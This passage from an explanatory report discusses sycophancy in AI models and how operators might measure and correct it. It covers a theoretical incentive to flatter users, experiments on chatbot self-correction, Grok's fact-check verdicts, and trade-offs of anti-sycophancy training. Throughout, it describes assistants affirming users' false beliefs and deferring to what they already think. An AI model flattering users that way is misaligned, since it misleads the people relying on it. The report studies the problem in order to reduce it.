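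A warning could instead tell people to check the answers, but in the mathematical model in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), this changes the problem without solving it. The company in the model wants its assistant to look reliable. If users mostly check answers that surprise them, the company benefits from answers close to what they already believe. If users check all answers equally often, the company benefits from answers that sound bolder than the evidence allows. The incentive to flatter weakens as the assistant's real reliability approaches the advertised level, which is a reason to advertise only measured accuracy. This result is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that companies or users behave this way.

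### Correcting a mistake afterwards

Even a good assistant will sometimes affirm a false claim, and the operator may only find out later. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* tested who should deliver the correction in an experiment with 120 people. A friendly chatbot called Drew made small talk with each participant and then told them something false about nutrition or sleep. After more small talk, a third of the participants got a correction from Drew, a third from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third from a web page.

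| Source of the correction | Fall in false belief (seven-point scale) | Trust in Drew afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.8 points | 5.59 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.0 points | 4.79 |
| Web page | 2.6 points | 4.76 |

All three corrections seem to have worked, and the differences in belief between them could be due to chance. But the analysis included only about 34 people per group, so one source could still be better than another by up to about a point. The difference in trust is statistically significant. People also rated Drew as more of an expert when it had corrected itself.

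Self-correction is clearly attractive to a company that wants to keep its users, but it's uncertain whether users should trust Drew so much. Some took the correction as a sign that Drew checks its claims and learns from its mistakes, although the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. Someone who trusts a chatbot more because it corrected one mistake may be more likely to believe its next one. An operator that uses self-correction should also tell people how often the assistant makes such mistakes.

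Timing is a bigger practical problem. Drew corrected itself within a conversation of about 15 minutes, but an operator might discover an error weeks later. It would then have to find and contact everyone who got the wrong answer, including people who never came back. By then, the father might have thrown out the coffee and told his sister to do the same. The experiment doesn't show how well a correction works after such a delay.

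### An assistant that contradicts by habit

A fact-checking assistant can't assume that doubtful claims are false. Wack and Warren studied posts that users had asked Grok about. Of the posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Perplexity checked a sample and, where it could reach a verdict, agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. If Grok's verdicts are right, an assistant that called all of these posts false would be wrong about half the time.

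Someone who wrongly rejects a true claim also has a misconception, and a fact-checker should correct it by confirming the claim. Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of the verdicts in a large collection of fact-checks were "true". They also cite experiments in which efforts against misinformation made people more sceptical of accurate information as well.

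Training a model to stand firm can also make it less likely to correct its own mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep their correct answers when a user pushed back without giving a reason. On one fact-checking test, Llama 3.1 then gave up correct answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also became about 50 points less likely to fix a wrong answer after seeing good evidence. Training the models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence reduced this trade-off but didn't remove it.

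Even before this training, all four models were on average 7 to 15 points less likely to accept evidence when the user presented it as her own claim. A user who paraphrased a reliable source might therefore fail to correct the assistant. Larger models may handle this better, but an operator should test for this problem before making its assistant less likely to change its answers.

Contradicting people can also drive them away. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people were less satisfied with the chatbot that put accuracy first than with the default one, and a student in Bo and colleagues' study distrusted a chatbot because it had disagreed. Users who leave because an assistant disagrees with them won't get its later corrections, though they have good reason to leave if the assistant was wrong.

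A fact-checking assistant might lose fewer users if it confirms what they get right. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake and then discuss them with GPT-4o, which was instructed to persuade people who were wrong and support those who were right. People changed their minds in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong judgement and kept their view in 99% of those they began with a right one. Overall, their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. This shows how much correct verdicts can help, but the researchers had first removed the six news items, out of 55, that their system misjudged.

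### A separate fact-checking mode?

An operator could put these changes into a mode that users switch on to check something. The mode could rephrase the user's message as a neutral question, ignore what the assistant remembers about the user, and always cite its sources. Chen and colleagues found that models correct far fewer false premises when the premises are part of a task than when they appear on their own, and the mode would help with that too.

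People might accept disagreement more readily in a fact-checking mode, where they have asked for a check. The operator could judge that mode by whether users' beliefs became more accurate, and keep using satisfaction ratings for conversations where people want company or help with an email. No one seems to have tested whether the same correction is more welcome in such a mode than in ordinary conversation.

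The main weakness of a separate mode is that people have to know when they need it. The father asking for a three-week plan doesn't think there is anything to check. Even when DeVerna and colleagues put a button under every headline, only about half of people opened nearly all the fact-checks, averaging 37 out of 40, while the rest opened seven or eight. People were also more likely to believe a false headline if they had chosen to open its fact-check, even when the chatbot called it false. But they may have opened it because they already found the headline plausible, so the fact-check didn't necessarily increase their belief.

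The fact-checking mode could also make the ordinary assistant seem more reliable than it is. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which labels on some false headlines made unlabelled ones seem more accurate. A user who knows about the mode might likewise assume that the assistant would have warned her about a false claim even with the mode off. The company might also put less effort into correcting claims outside the mode.

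Relying on any fact-checker could weaken people's own skills. In Rani and colleagues' study, participants judged new items without help after each session, and their accuracy was 15 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so tiredness or harder items could explain the fall. Participants' accuracy before they used the chatbot in each session didn't fall significantly.

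A popular fact-checking chatbot may also draw people away from other ways of correcting claims. The publication Indicator describes research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on Community Notes, the system in which X's users write and rate corrections. In the three months after Grok arrived on X, people wrote, requested and rated fewer notes than expected from the earlier trend, though other changes at X could have contributed.

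A separate mode therefore makes sense as an addition to an assistant that already corrects false claims. The ordinary assistant could tell the father in one sentence that coffee doesn't affect height, then offer the mode for the studies and details. The mode would be a poor substitute for that correction, because the people who most need correcting are often the least likely to ask.

### What the operator should publish

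An assistant's overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 1,000 people ask about false claims, and 100 of them already believe the claim they ask about. Two assistants each give 900 correct answers, so both companies could advertise 90% accuracy. The first assistant defers to the believers and gives all 100 of them a wrong answer. The second makes its mistakes at random, so it gives only about 10 believers a wrong answer and corrects about 90.

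Operators should publish the assistant's accuracy separately for users who believe a claim, doubt it or give no opinion. They should test it on true claims, unsettled claims and false claims that appear within a task. Operators should also report how often the assistant says it is unsure, so that a company can't lower its error rate just by having the assistant avoid answers.

Assistants need to be tested separately on new claims. Since February 2026, Full Fact has asked several models neutrally worded questions just before publishing its own fact-checks. An operator could pay independent fact-checkers to do this regularly, and should also publish how often the fact-checkers agree with each other. Grok-3's 57.9% agreement would look much worse than it is if readers didn't know that agreement among the human fact-checkers was 59.3%.

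The most useful measure would be how accurate users' beliefs are before and after they read an answer. An operator could ask a random sample of consenting users how likely they think a claim is to be true, from 0 to 100, and ask again after the answer. The Brier score would measure how far each rating is from the truth. The operator could also randomly give some of these users ordinary search results instead, to show how much the assistant adds.

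The operator should report these scores separately for people who started out right and people who started out wrong, since one group's gains could offset the other's losses in an average. It should also measure both how many people switched sides and how far the rest moved, two outcomes that Wu and colleagues distinguish. A third rating a few weeks later would show whether the changes lasted.

People who agree to rate their beliefs may be more open to correction than people who don't, and asking them for a rating may make them read the answer more carefully. The operator should report how many people declined to give ratings and how many did not return for the last one.

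When the operator discovers that the assistant has given a wrong answer, it should publish how many people received that answer, how many of them it reached with a correction, and how long that took. It should also let outsiders check these figures. Indicator can run a public dashboard of the posts that attract the most fact-checking requests to Grok because those requests and Grok's answers are public. Conversations with most assistants are private, so independent researchers would need test access and anonymised results from the operator.
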